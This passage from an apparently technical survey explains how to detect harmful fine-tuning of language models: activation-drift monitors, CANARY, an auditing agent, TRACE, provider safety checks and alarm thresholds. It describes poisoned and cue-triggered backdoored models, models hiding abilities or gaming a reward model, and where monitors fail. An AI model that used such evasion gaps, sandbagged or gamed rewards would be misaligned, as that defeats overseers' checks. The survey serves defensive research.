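The drift vector doesn't yet say whether the model has become dangerous. To find out what different kinds of drift lead to, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four models 12 times with LoRA, using insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers to harmful requests. At each checkpoint the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of usable answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. A regression then learned to predict this rate from the seven drift values. In the small example, it might have learned

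predicted rate (%) = −10 × harmlessness drift − 40 × honesty drift

which gives 2 + 6.4 = 8.4% for the checkpoint above. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%. The researchers chose 6% using only the calibration data. It lies between 1.4%, which is one bad answer in 72, and about 8%, where they consider misalignment to become noticeable.

### Results on new datasets

The test used three datasets that the regression had not seen: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and the number sequences that were meant to cause misalignment but didn't. These runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 had a measured misalignment rate above 6%. With a random forest (the average of many decision trees) as the regression, the monitor missed four of the 217, or 1.8%, and raised five false alarms on the other 251, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Its AUROC was 0.989.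 The researchers also trained monitors on other inputs:

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Rebuilt "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of change in the raw activations | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
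| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits matters. With seven unrelated directions, such as formality and humour, a random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions it missed 43.9%. But the names of the traits shouldn't be taken too literally. With honesty alone, the miss rate was only 2.8%, and the most useful traits differed from model to model. The researchers treat their seven traits as a joint set of coordinates and do not claim that each one measures the behaviour it is named after.

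The random forest's advantage over the linear regression also deserves some caution. When the team left out one calibration dataset at a time, the random forest averaged only 71.7% accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on dangerous and safe checkpoints). Without the bad medical advice dataset, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints on Llama and all of them on Qwen and Gemma. Two of the three test datasets consist of bad advice, so the good test results may depend on the calibration data including bad advice.

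A later check partly addresses this concern. The researchers removed every advice dataset from the calibration and added number sequences and stories about reckless sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they removed the sports stories as well, it missed 68%. That removal left no dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma, and only three for Llama. So the monitor can detect harm from an unfamiliar topic, but its calibration data needs to include examples of a model going wrong in some way.

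Monitoring the internal state also requires judged answers. Calibration for one model takes 12 fine-tunes with 13 checkpoints each and 72 answers per checkpoint, or 11,232 answers in total, and GPT-4o grades each answer once for alignment and once for coherence. After that, each checkpoint needs only 115 passes and no generated text. This could pay off for a company that fine-tunes the same model every week, but a pharmacy that does so twice a year would find it cheaper to test the answers directly.

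### Why the size of the drift is not enough

Nghiem and colleagues found that most of the drift followed one axis, a combination of traits that accounted for 78.6% of the variance across the final calibration checkpoints. A model that moves along this axis mainly becomes less harmless, less helpful and more inclined to seek power. The overlap between the trait directions doesn't explain this pattern, because the raw activations also changed mostly along a few directions.

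The distance along this axis is not a reliable anomaly score, because checkpoints that have moved equally far can have different predicted misalignment rates. If the axis in the small example has a weight of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.6 for honesty, a checkpoint with drift (−0.20, −0.16) has moved 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.256 along it. A second checkpoint with drift (−0.32, 0) has moved the same distance. The regression predicts a misalignment rate of 8.4% for the first and 3.2% for the second, because only the first has lost honesty.

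The two Llama runs mentioned earlier both moved about 0.49 along the axis, but training on insecure code led to 4.0% misaligned answers and training on subtly wrong advice led to 29.2%. Across the whole test, a monitor that used only the distance along the axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The direction of the drift vector alone was also unreliable. In Llama and Gemma, the drift vectors for harmless maths training and for bad medical advice pointed in almost the same direction, but the maths vector was shorter.

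Long harmless training can also move a model far along the axis. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca for 626 steps. The misalignment rate stayed below 6%, yet an alarm that used only the distance along the axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration and giving the monitor the number of training steps as well as the distance. The new monitor raised no false alarms for three of the models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints for Gemma, while still detecting every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice. A logistic regression that used all seven traits and the step count worked less well, flagging 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints.

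These Alpaca runs count as harmless because the 72 questions are mostly open-ended and do not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. In other experiments, training on Alpaca weakened refusals considerably. A monitor calibrated on this misalignment rate could therefore work as designed and still raise no alarm while the pharmacy's model became more willing to help with forgery.

### The matched benign control

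A stricter test compares harmful and harmless data under the same training recipe. For each run, Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from the sports dataset, where the original answers are first-person stories endorsing reckless behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each prompt. The team trained all four models three times on each version, giving 12 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in the content of the answers.

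The reckless stories led to average misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, and the careful ones to less than 0.5%. The careful stories still caused a lot of drift, 72% as much as the reckless stories in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. But the monitor's predicted misalignment rate for the careful runs was only 21% of its prediction for the reckless runs in Llama, and 39% in Qwen. The monitor evidently detected something about the content of the stories, not just that training had taken place.

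Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. All six missed checkpoints had measured rates between 6.06% and 8.33%. With 72 questions, one answer can move a checkpoint across the 6% line, so some of these misses may be labelling errors. However, four of the six came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

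### Whether the internal signal comes first

In Nghiem and colleagues' test, activations mostly did not give the early warning that supporters of this approach hope for. The monitor raised its alarm before the checkpoint where the misalignment rate crossed 6% in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It did so at that checkpoint in 16 runs and after it in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The five false alarms were all early alarms in runs that later crossed 6%.

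Better evidence for an early signal comes from experiments that vary the amount of bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different shares of insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on a misalignment test with 44 prompts. The score was above zero by the time the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored 0%. Kaplan's experiments include a case where internal readings changed but the answers did not.

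These two kinds of result are compatible, because when only a small share of the data is bad, the internal shift can be real but too small to change the answers much. A monitor that learns to predict the misalignment rate will classify that shift as harmless. An operator who wants an early warning would have to set the alarm on the internal shift itself and accept alarms about models that pass every test. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was fairly easy, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a judge model could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They don't yet know whether the approach would find a problem that nobody had identified.

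### Where the calibration stops working

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on LoRA runs, where drift built up over about 60 steps. When they trained all the weights instead, drift reached its plateau within the first 10 steps, so the distance a model had moved no longer showed how far its misalignment had progressed. The LoRA-calibrated monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of about 0.93, so the main problem was the alarm level. Lowering it to a predicted rate of 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed the correct labels to work that out.

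Other changes caused similar trouble:

| Change from the calibration | Result |
|---|---|
| Reworded trait prompts | Misses rise from 1.8% to 8.8% |
| Phi-4, a different model with 14 billion parameters | No misses, 7.4% false positives |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters | Every dangerous checkpoint missed |
| The same Qwen model, after recalibration | 16.4% missed |
| Fine-tuning that starts from a misaligned model | No alarm at any tested level |

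The last case matters for a company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly. The monitor measures drift from the model's starting point, so if an earlier fine-tune has already damaged the model, another may add little drift. Recalibrating on damaged models didn't restore a good balance between misses and false alarms. The pharmacy would need to keep measuring from the last version it had good reason to trust. Nghiem and colleagues also leave open how well the monitor would work against deliberately hidden behaviour or after reinforcement learning.

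### CANARY

A method that needs no record of earlier misalignment would avoid much of this calibration. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes one for the case where someone has slipped a few harmful examples into an otherwise good training set. The method runs the same 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It passes the difference Δh through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, deletes the features that seem to reflect only style and formatting, and squares the length of what remains:

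S(x) = ‖filtered Δh(x)‖²

The anomaly score is the average of S over the prompts. The alarm level is the average score of clean fine-tunes plus two standard deviations. For example, if clean fine-tunes average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the alarm sounds above 11.2. About 2.3% of clean fine-tunes would exceed this level if their scores were normally distributed. The method requires no labelled prompts, but it does require a trusted original model and some fine-tunes known to be clean.

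The main tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, trained on medical advice. Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 when 1% of the examples were harmful, or ten bad answers among 1,000 for the pharmacy. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text at the same rates gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score did not respond to every kind of added data. With 5% harmful examples, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, but SmolLM2 reached about 0.82.

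The paper claims that no method that examines outputs can detect contamination below 7.5%, because a technique for amplifying the differences between two models produced no harmful text below that level. But the evaluation used only 30 prompts, and finding no harmful answers in a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. In a separate test of distinguishing harmful prompts from others, comparing the two models' token probabilities worked as well as CANARY, and both had an AUROC of 0.96.

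Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. At 1% contamination, the average score of contaminated models lay 3.28 standard deviations above that of clean ones, and at 20% it lay 3.67 above. If the score rose in proportion to the share of harmful data, as the paper's formula for its detection limit assumes, the second gap should be about 20 times the first. The formula is

r* = Φ⁻¹(A) σ√2 / c

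where r* is the smallest detectable share of harmful data, A the desired AUROC, Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function, σ the standard deviation of the scores and c the rise in the score per unit of contamination. With the values given for the small Qwen model, σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25, an AUROC of 0.95 requires a harmful share of about 5.5%. The paper puts the limit at 0.3%, where the same formula gives an AUROC of about 0.54. Perhaps the published values contain a mistake, or perhaps the score responds to something other than the amount of harmful data.

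The clearest weakness is in detecting LoRA fine-tuning. At rank 4, where each weight matrix can change in only four independent directions, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that an attacker gains little from this, because such a restricted update can't implant much lasting harm. Nghiem and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for at least one model. At rank 4, Mistral 7B still averaged 18% misaligned answers across three datasets, although the other three models averaged 6% or less.

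A single-author preprint whose code was not yet public in June 2026 is not enough to establish detection at 1%, but it makes the idea worth testing on larger models. Kaplan notes that neither CANARY nor the trait-space monitor reports a null test. CANARY would benefit most from adding many clean fine-tunes on different harmless datasets, because its alarm level depends entirely on how much the scores of those fine-tunes vary.

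### Who can use these methods

All of these methods require access to activations, so in practice only someone who holds the model's weights can use them. The pharmacy could use them if it ran an open model on its own servers. If it used a closed model through an API, it would receive only text and perhaps a few log probabilities, and would have to rely on the provider to monitor the model's internal state. Outside auditors and regulators are usually in the same position. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service has both the original weights and the customer's fine-tuned version, and could compare the two before releasing the new model.

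## The view that the fine-tuning job itself must be examined

A provider that sells fine-tuning holds the customer's training data and the order for the job. Some researchers argue that an investigator also needs these, because a drift score shows how far a model has moved but not why. Suppose the pharmacy's new model complies with 30% of requests for forged prescriptions, up from 6%. Training on a thousand good answers about deliveries could have caused this by accident, or a contractor could have slipped a few answers that help forgers into the training file. The score might be the same either way, but the file would probably look different. The order shows who asked for the job and for what purpose. The investigator can then use the old and new models to check whether something suspicious in the file changed the model's behaviour.

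### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, automated this kind of investigation. Their auditor is a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can use six tools in any order:

- view single examples from the training data
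- have other models read the whole dataset in chunks and summarise anything suspicious
- send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts
- run the same benchmark in a form adapted to what it has found in the data
- write and run Python code

When the agent has gathered enough evidence, it writes a report and gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 0 to 2 as minimal risk and 9 to 10 as severe and systematic safety failure. With a threshold of 9, a job that scores 9 or 10 counts as adversarial. An audit that uses both the data and model queries takes about 24 turns and costs about $1, compared with an average of $120 for a fine-tuning job.

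Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned GPT models, with 20 audits per model for each set of tools and more than 1,400 audits in all. Eight of the models came from attacks in the research literature. Some stopped refusing requests under a particular prompt, exchanged encoded harmful text, or misbehaved only when given a cue. Others were trained on insecure code, on a dataset with 1% harmful examples, or on number sequences written by a misaligned model. A standard content filter flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. The five benign models were trained on Alpaca, a set of helpful conversations, protein sequences, texts in Kashmiri, and the educational version of the insecure code.

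| Tools | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Model queries | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, queries, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
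| Data, queries, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, queries, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Model queries alone were little better than chance, and the training data alone did better than the benchmark alone. The training data help because the agent can use them to find the conditions under which a model misbehaves. One harmful model gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the benchmark prompts under an ordinary system prompt. Under a system prompt that the agent had found in the training data, and would otherwise have had to guess, it gave harmful answers to 51%. The original model gave harmful answers to 5.3% with that prompt, so most of the difference came from the fine-tuning.

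Reading the data was enough to detect some attacks but not all. The agent usually looks at only a few examples, so when just 1% were harmful, it missed them until it could use the summaries. The number sequences had the lowest detection rate because nothing in them looks harmful.

Extra tools sometimes made the results worse. When the agent could query the model as well as inspect the training data, the AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.788. With more tools, the agent gave the harmful models higher and more consistent scores, but it also gave some benign models higher scores. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong auditor can eventually get harmful answers out of a benign model, so each added tool gives the auditor another chance to find fault with a harmless job.

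### How firm the 1% is

In the main result, the agent has all the tools and detects 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Each configuration had only 100 benign audits, so 1% means one audit. Raising the threshold from 9 to 10 removes that false alarm but cuts detection to 6.2%. Half of the 160 audits of harmful models must therefore have scored exactly 9, as did one benign audit.

The row above it in the table shows how much can depend on such an audit. Removing Python lowers detection to 4.2% at 1% false positives, but barely changes it at 5% and leaves the AUROC the same. The drop at 1% probably occurs because at least one benign audit scored 10 without Python, so no threshold could exclude it. A safer summary is that an agent with the data, model queries and at least one further tool detected between 51% and 60% of attacks at 5% false positives. The configuration with the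 adapted benchmark looks the most dependable, because it detected 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms.

The 100 audits covered the same five harmless models 20 times each. A provider needs to know how many harmless jobs the agent would flag, and five models are a small sample for estimating that. Even if the agent regularly flagged 45% of all harmless jobs, there would be a 5% chance that it would flag none of five random jobs. If all 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The researchers also chose the threshold of 9 from the same audits they used to report the detection rate. When attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even at a true false alarm rate of 1%.

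The benign models were also not entirely harmless. The Kashmiri model sometimes tried to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly incoherent. The protein model answered questions about using proteins as weapons that the original model had refused. One audit gave it a 6, the same score that another audit gave the harmful model trained on number sequences, so no threshold could have separated the two. Flagging the protein model would count as a false positive in the table, but a provider might well want to know about its answers before release.

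This exposes a mismatch in the grading, because the researchers label a model adversarial or benign by the purpose of its training data but instruct the agent to score danger. A model can be dangerous without having been trained for an adversarial purpose, or the reverse. In one audit of the plain insecure-code model, the agent reported that the model systematically wrote code with security holes and gave harmful answers to 11% of the benchmark prompts, yet it scored the job 8, which is below the threshold. The agent's written reports are often a better guide to the purpose than the score. In several, the agent named the prompt or cue that set off the harmful behaviour and explained how the training data taught it.

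Several audits of the same job can make the verdict more stable. When a second agent reviewed ten audits and then investigated further, using only the data and model queries, it detected 49.4% of the attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. This costs more than ten times as much as a single audit, but at about $1 per audit it would still be a modest addition to a $120 job. Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still often evade the detector and that it needs more work before anyone deploys it.

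### Later methods that do without the training data

Auditors outside the provider rarely have the training data, and several methods from 2026 try to work with the models alone. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a common test for such methods. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an investigator agent that can use different tools, so that researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

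In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a single LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model state its learned behaviour when asked. They used nearly 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to show a known behaviour, to train it. An auditor can then attach the adapter to an unknown fine-tune of the same model. On *AuditBench*, an agent identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with this tool and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

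Shenoy and colleagues also applied the adapter to nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests in code. A summary of the models' self-descriptions included the harmful behaviour in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one of five runs for seven of the nine models. This figure is not directly comparable to the auditing agent's 56.2%, because each summary contained five guesses and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The test included no benign models, so it gives no false positive rate. In a separate test, the adapter reported that a model was hiding its abilities in 33.0% of answers from models that did so and in 15.8% of answers from models that did not.

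The adapter was weaker at explaining why a model behaves as it does. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. With the adapter, it reported 16 of its 52 habits but never reported that they all aimed at a high score.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, examine the weights without running the model. Their method, TRACE, starts from reference fine-tunes of the same original model. Some learned to comply with harmful requests, others to refuse them, and others to do ordinary tasks. The method approximates the weight change ΔW of an unknown fine-tune as a mixture:

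ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Here μ_C is the average weight change of the references that learned to comply, and μ_N is the average for the two harmless kinds, with equal weight for each. The coefficients γ_C and γ_N can't be negative, and the method chooses them to make the approximation as close as possible. The anomaly score is

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. If the best fit for the pharmacy's new model were γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the score would be 0.25. This is a position between the references and doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

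In four tests, the size of the weight change alone separated harmful from harmless fine-tunes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74, while TRACE reached 0.91 to 1.00. In the strictest test, both fine-tunes in each pair used the same harmful prompts and the same recipe, but one was trained on answers that complied and the other on answers that refused. TRACE's AUROC in that test was 0.988. Bao and colleagues also ran Parekh's CANARY on their four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.73. Parekh had reported 1.000 on a much smaller model. Bao and colleagues had to adapt the method to their setting, which may account for part of the gap.

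These results count against the claim that an investigator always needs the training data. But TRACE detects mainly the kind of harm that its references represent. On models that became toxic only in response to a cue, its AUROC was 0.232, so it usually ranked the harmful models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding references for that kind of attack raised the average to 0.721, ranging from 0.56 to 0.99 across the four models. An auditor who can read the training file doesn't need to know in advance which kind of harm to expect. TRACE also measures what the answers taught the model, not why someone chose them, so a harmful model that a security team trains for its own tests would presumably score as high as an attacker's.

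*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities and sampled answers of the original and fine-tuned models across a list of tasks to find the one where someone has planted biased content. The paper acknowledges that changes from harmless fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from planted ones. Its second stage can flag words that the model learned from a legitimate training task, and an auditor with the training file could easily rule these out.

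The provider can also screen the data before training to prevent accidental damage. *DataShield* measures how far each example would push the model's activations towards compliance and flags those that would push them furthest, even if they look harmless. A flag is a reason to remove the example, but it is not evidence about the customer's intent.

### What providers check before release

The checks that providers describe publicly are simpler than this kind of audit. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm and illicit advice. Each category has a fixed pass threshold, which the guide doesn't give. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide still advises customers to run their own tests.

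Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. The first scans the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. The second simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Customers can't change the thresholds.

Neither document mentions a comparison with the original model, so the checks appear to measure how harmful the fine-tuned model is, not how much it has changed. A model that starts well below the threshold could become much worse and still pass. The tests also resemble the benchmark-only auditor, which detected 19.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Egler and colleagues made all eight of their harmful models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and report that the models got past the defences then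 in place. That was in 2025, and OpenAI may have strengthened its checks since.

OpenAI is also phasing out its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* states that the service closed to new customers in May 2026 and that existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft still lets its current customers fine-tune GPT-4o. Companies that move to open models instead will have to check their fine-tuning jobs themselves.

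### The records an audit needs

An audit may take place months after the job, when a customer complains or someone discovers a new kind of attack. The investigator then has to establish which data the job used. A hash helps with this because it is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. If the pharmacy stores the hash of its training file, it can later show that a file is the one it uploaded.

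A hash of the submitted training file doesn't show that the provider trained on that file. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that a malicious employee of the provider could alter the training set for the run and restore it afterwards, and the customer would be unable to tell. The training software therefore needs to compute the hash from the data it reads during the run and store it where the people running the job can't change it. A matching hash then shows that the investigator is reading the right file, but not that the data are harmless.

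The job log should record who ordered the job, its stated purpose, the exact version of the original model, the settings and the random seed. It should also include the result and version of each safety check. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer wrote that a model had failed the checks although an earlier one trained with the same data, seed and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. This is only one report, but without a record of the check's version, an investigator might mistake such a failure for a change in the model.

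OpenAI's customers can look up the results by category in the job log. Microsoft stores only whether the model was deployable, so a later investigator can't tell whether it passed easily or narrowly.

The original model is harder to preserve, because customers of a closed model can't download its weights. Stored answers are only a partial substitute, because the auditing agent asks both models new questions based on what it finds in the training data. OpenAI keeps checkpoints only from the last three passes over the data, and it retires the original models after some years. Microsoft has announced that fine-tuned models can stay in service after the original retires, but a comparison needs both. One of the eight harmful models in the test by Egler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on September 28, 2026, so outsiders can presumably no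 longer repeat that audit.

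## Where the alarm threshold should be set

The auditing agent called a fine-tuning job adversarial at a score of 9 out of 10. The trait-space monitor raised its alarm at a predicted misalignment rate of 6%, and the survey of 189 endpoints reported a change only at 12 standard deviations. None of these thresholds would suit another monitor. A lower threshold catches more real changes but raises more false alarms, and researchers disagree about which error to accept. Those who want every change reported favour strict thresholds, while those who monitor chosen behaviours often prefer looser ones, because a company that updates its model every week can't stop for every small shift. The toxicity tolerances tried by Richter and colleagues differed by a factor of 20, from 0.0038 to 0.076 (the distance to a model trained to refuse less).

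### The rules in use

Monitors mostly use one of these rules or a close relative:

| Rule | Alarm when | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed band | PSI > 0.25 | A given value means the same at any sample size |
| Quantile of the null test | score > (1 − α) quantile of the null scores | Future noise resembles the noise in the null test |
| Standard deviations | score > μ + kσ | Scores are roughly normal, with known μ and σ |
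| Cumulative sum | Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − a) > h | The same, and successive scores are independent |
| Sequential test | wealth ≥ 1/α | No bet has a positive expected return while the model stays within the tolerance |

The fixed bands for the population stability index (PSI) come from credit scoring. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 text by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 called for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 for an investigation, and one above 0.25 possibly for a new model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these bands without considering the rates of false alarms or misses.

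Those rates depend heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, comparing n answers in B categories with a known baseline gives an average index of about (B − 1)/n. With ten categories and 50 answers, that is 0.18, which is high enough to prompt an investigation even though nothing has changed. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with an unchanged population, the index exceeded 0.25 in 23.6% of such samples, but in only 0.9% of samples of 100. When they simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1, the index exceeded 0.25 in 54.6% of samples of 50 and 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the last figure as a failure to detect the shift, but a true index of 0.1 ought to stay below a threshold of 0.25, so the question is whether that threshold is set correctly.

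Alarm thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 on the population stability index are much too high for catching rare failures after a fine-tune. If the pharmacy's failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the index is only 0.007. The rate would have to reach about 6.3% before the index passed 0.10, and 11% before it passed 0.25.

A critical value that depends on the sample partly fixes this. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the critical value should fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of categories. But a test for any change has the opposite fault in large samples. With a million answers and a known baseline of 1%, a rise to 1.03% is three standard errors from the baseline, and few operators would want an alarm for it. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability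 index*, chose the index partly because existing techniques may not suit comparisons of large datasets. Potgieter and colleagues instead set a tolerance δ, such as five percentage points in any category, and raise an alarm only when there is evidence of a larger shift. Two values of δ give an amber and a red alarm level. In their method, δ can't exceed the share of the smallest baseline category, so a pharmacy with a 1% failure category could tolerate a shift of at most one percentage point.

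To set the threshold at **the null quantile**, the operator runs m null tests on their own model, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1). With 99 null tests and α = 0.05, this is the 95th score, and an unchanged model will exceed it about 5% of the time, however the noise is distributed. A false positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 null tests. Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 for each of their five models.

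Small changes can still be indistinguishable from noise. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measured drift in a group of language models that answer questions together, where one member turns hostile. The distance between two clean samples was 0.033. When the hostile behaviour took up a tenth of the later sample, the distance was practically the same, at 0.036. At a fifth, it was clearly higher, at 0.074. The noise also differed between question sets, from 0.068 on medical questions to 0.110 on MMLU.

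A fine-tune can make the null test out of date, because the new model may vary more than the old one, as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did. Nearly every declared fine-tune will also exceed a threshold based on an unchanged model. Testing whether the pharmacy's fine-tune did more damage than a harmless one therefore requires a threshold based on matched benign controls. With 19 controls, setting the threshold at their highest score gives a false positive rate of 5%, but few companies will pay for 19 extra fine-tunes.

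**Mean plus k standard deviations** needs fewer null tests because it assumes the shape of the noise. If scores are normally distributed and the limits are three standard deviations on both sides, false alarms occur on average once in 370 checks. Counts of rare failures aren't normally distributed, though. If the pharmacy grades 100 answers a week and the true failure rate is 1%, the upper limit is 1% + 3 × 0.995% ≈ 3.99%, so four failures trigger an alarm. Chance produces four or more failures in 1.8% of weeks, compared with the 0.135% predicted by the normal distribution.

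The survey's threshold of 12 standard deviations is less extreme than it looks because the survey made so many checks. Chauvin and colleagues followed their endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms even if the scores were normally distributed. But 12 standard deviations don't guarantee few false alarms either, because some distributions place as much as 1/(1 + k²) of their scores above μ + kσ, which is 0.7% for k = 12. This is presumably one reason the survey also required a minimum score of 1.0. The survey computed μ and σ from the last 100 scores, so the high scores after a real change could also inflate σ and make another change within the next few days harder to detect.

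**The cumulative sum chart**, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would each stay below the limit. It first converts each score to standard deviations, zₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ. It then subtracts an allowance a, usually half the shift the operator wants to detect, and never lets the total fall below zero. Suppose the pharmacy grades 1,000 answers a week, with a baseline failure rate of 2% and therefore σ ≈ 0.44 points. With a = 0.5 and h = 5:

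| Week | Failure rate | zₜ | Cₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.6 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No single week reaches the three-standard-deviation limit of 3.3%. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a two-sided CUSUM with these settings raises a false alarm after 465 checks on average, which is almost nine years of weekly checks or 19 days of hourly ones. The chart detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 checks on average, compared with 43.9 for three-standard-deviation limits. For a shift of three standard deviations, those limits are slightly faster, taking 2.0 checks compared with 2.6, so factories often run both charts.

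Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero suits the weeks after a release. It cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift to 6.35 checks, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 checks.

CUSUM depends on correct values for the mean and spread, and these can change with the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, the CUSUM detected drift in six of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and one of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold on another measure detected 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but raised false alarms in six and three of 12 stable conversations, respectively. These are different models rather than fine-tuned versions of one, so a small fine-tune would probably disrupt the calibration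 less.

The assumed noise distribution also affects how quickly a monitor raises an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tests methods for detecting the point within an answer where a model starts making things up. At the same false alarm rate, a CUSUM based on normally distributed features took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, while one using a statistic learned from data took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it detected.

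**Sequential tests** such as the betting test limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM on an unchanged model will eventually raise one. That limit applies to a single test, so the overall chance grows with each restart. If the pharmacy starts a new test after each of ten releases a year, with α = 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40%. Keeping the yearly total at 5% means allowing 0.5% per test, which raises the alarm threshold for the imaginary wealth from 20 to 200.

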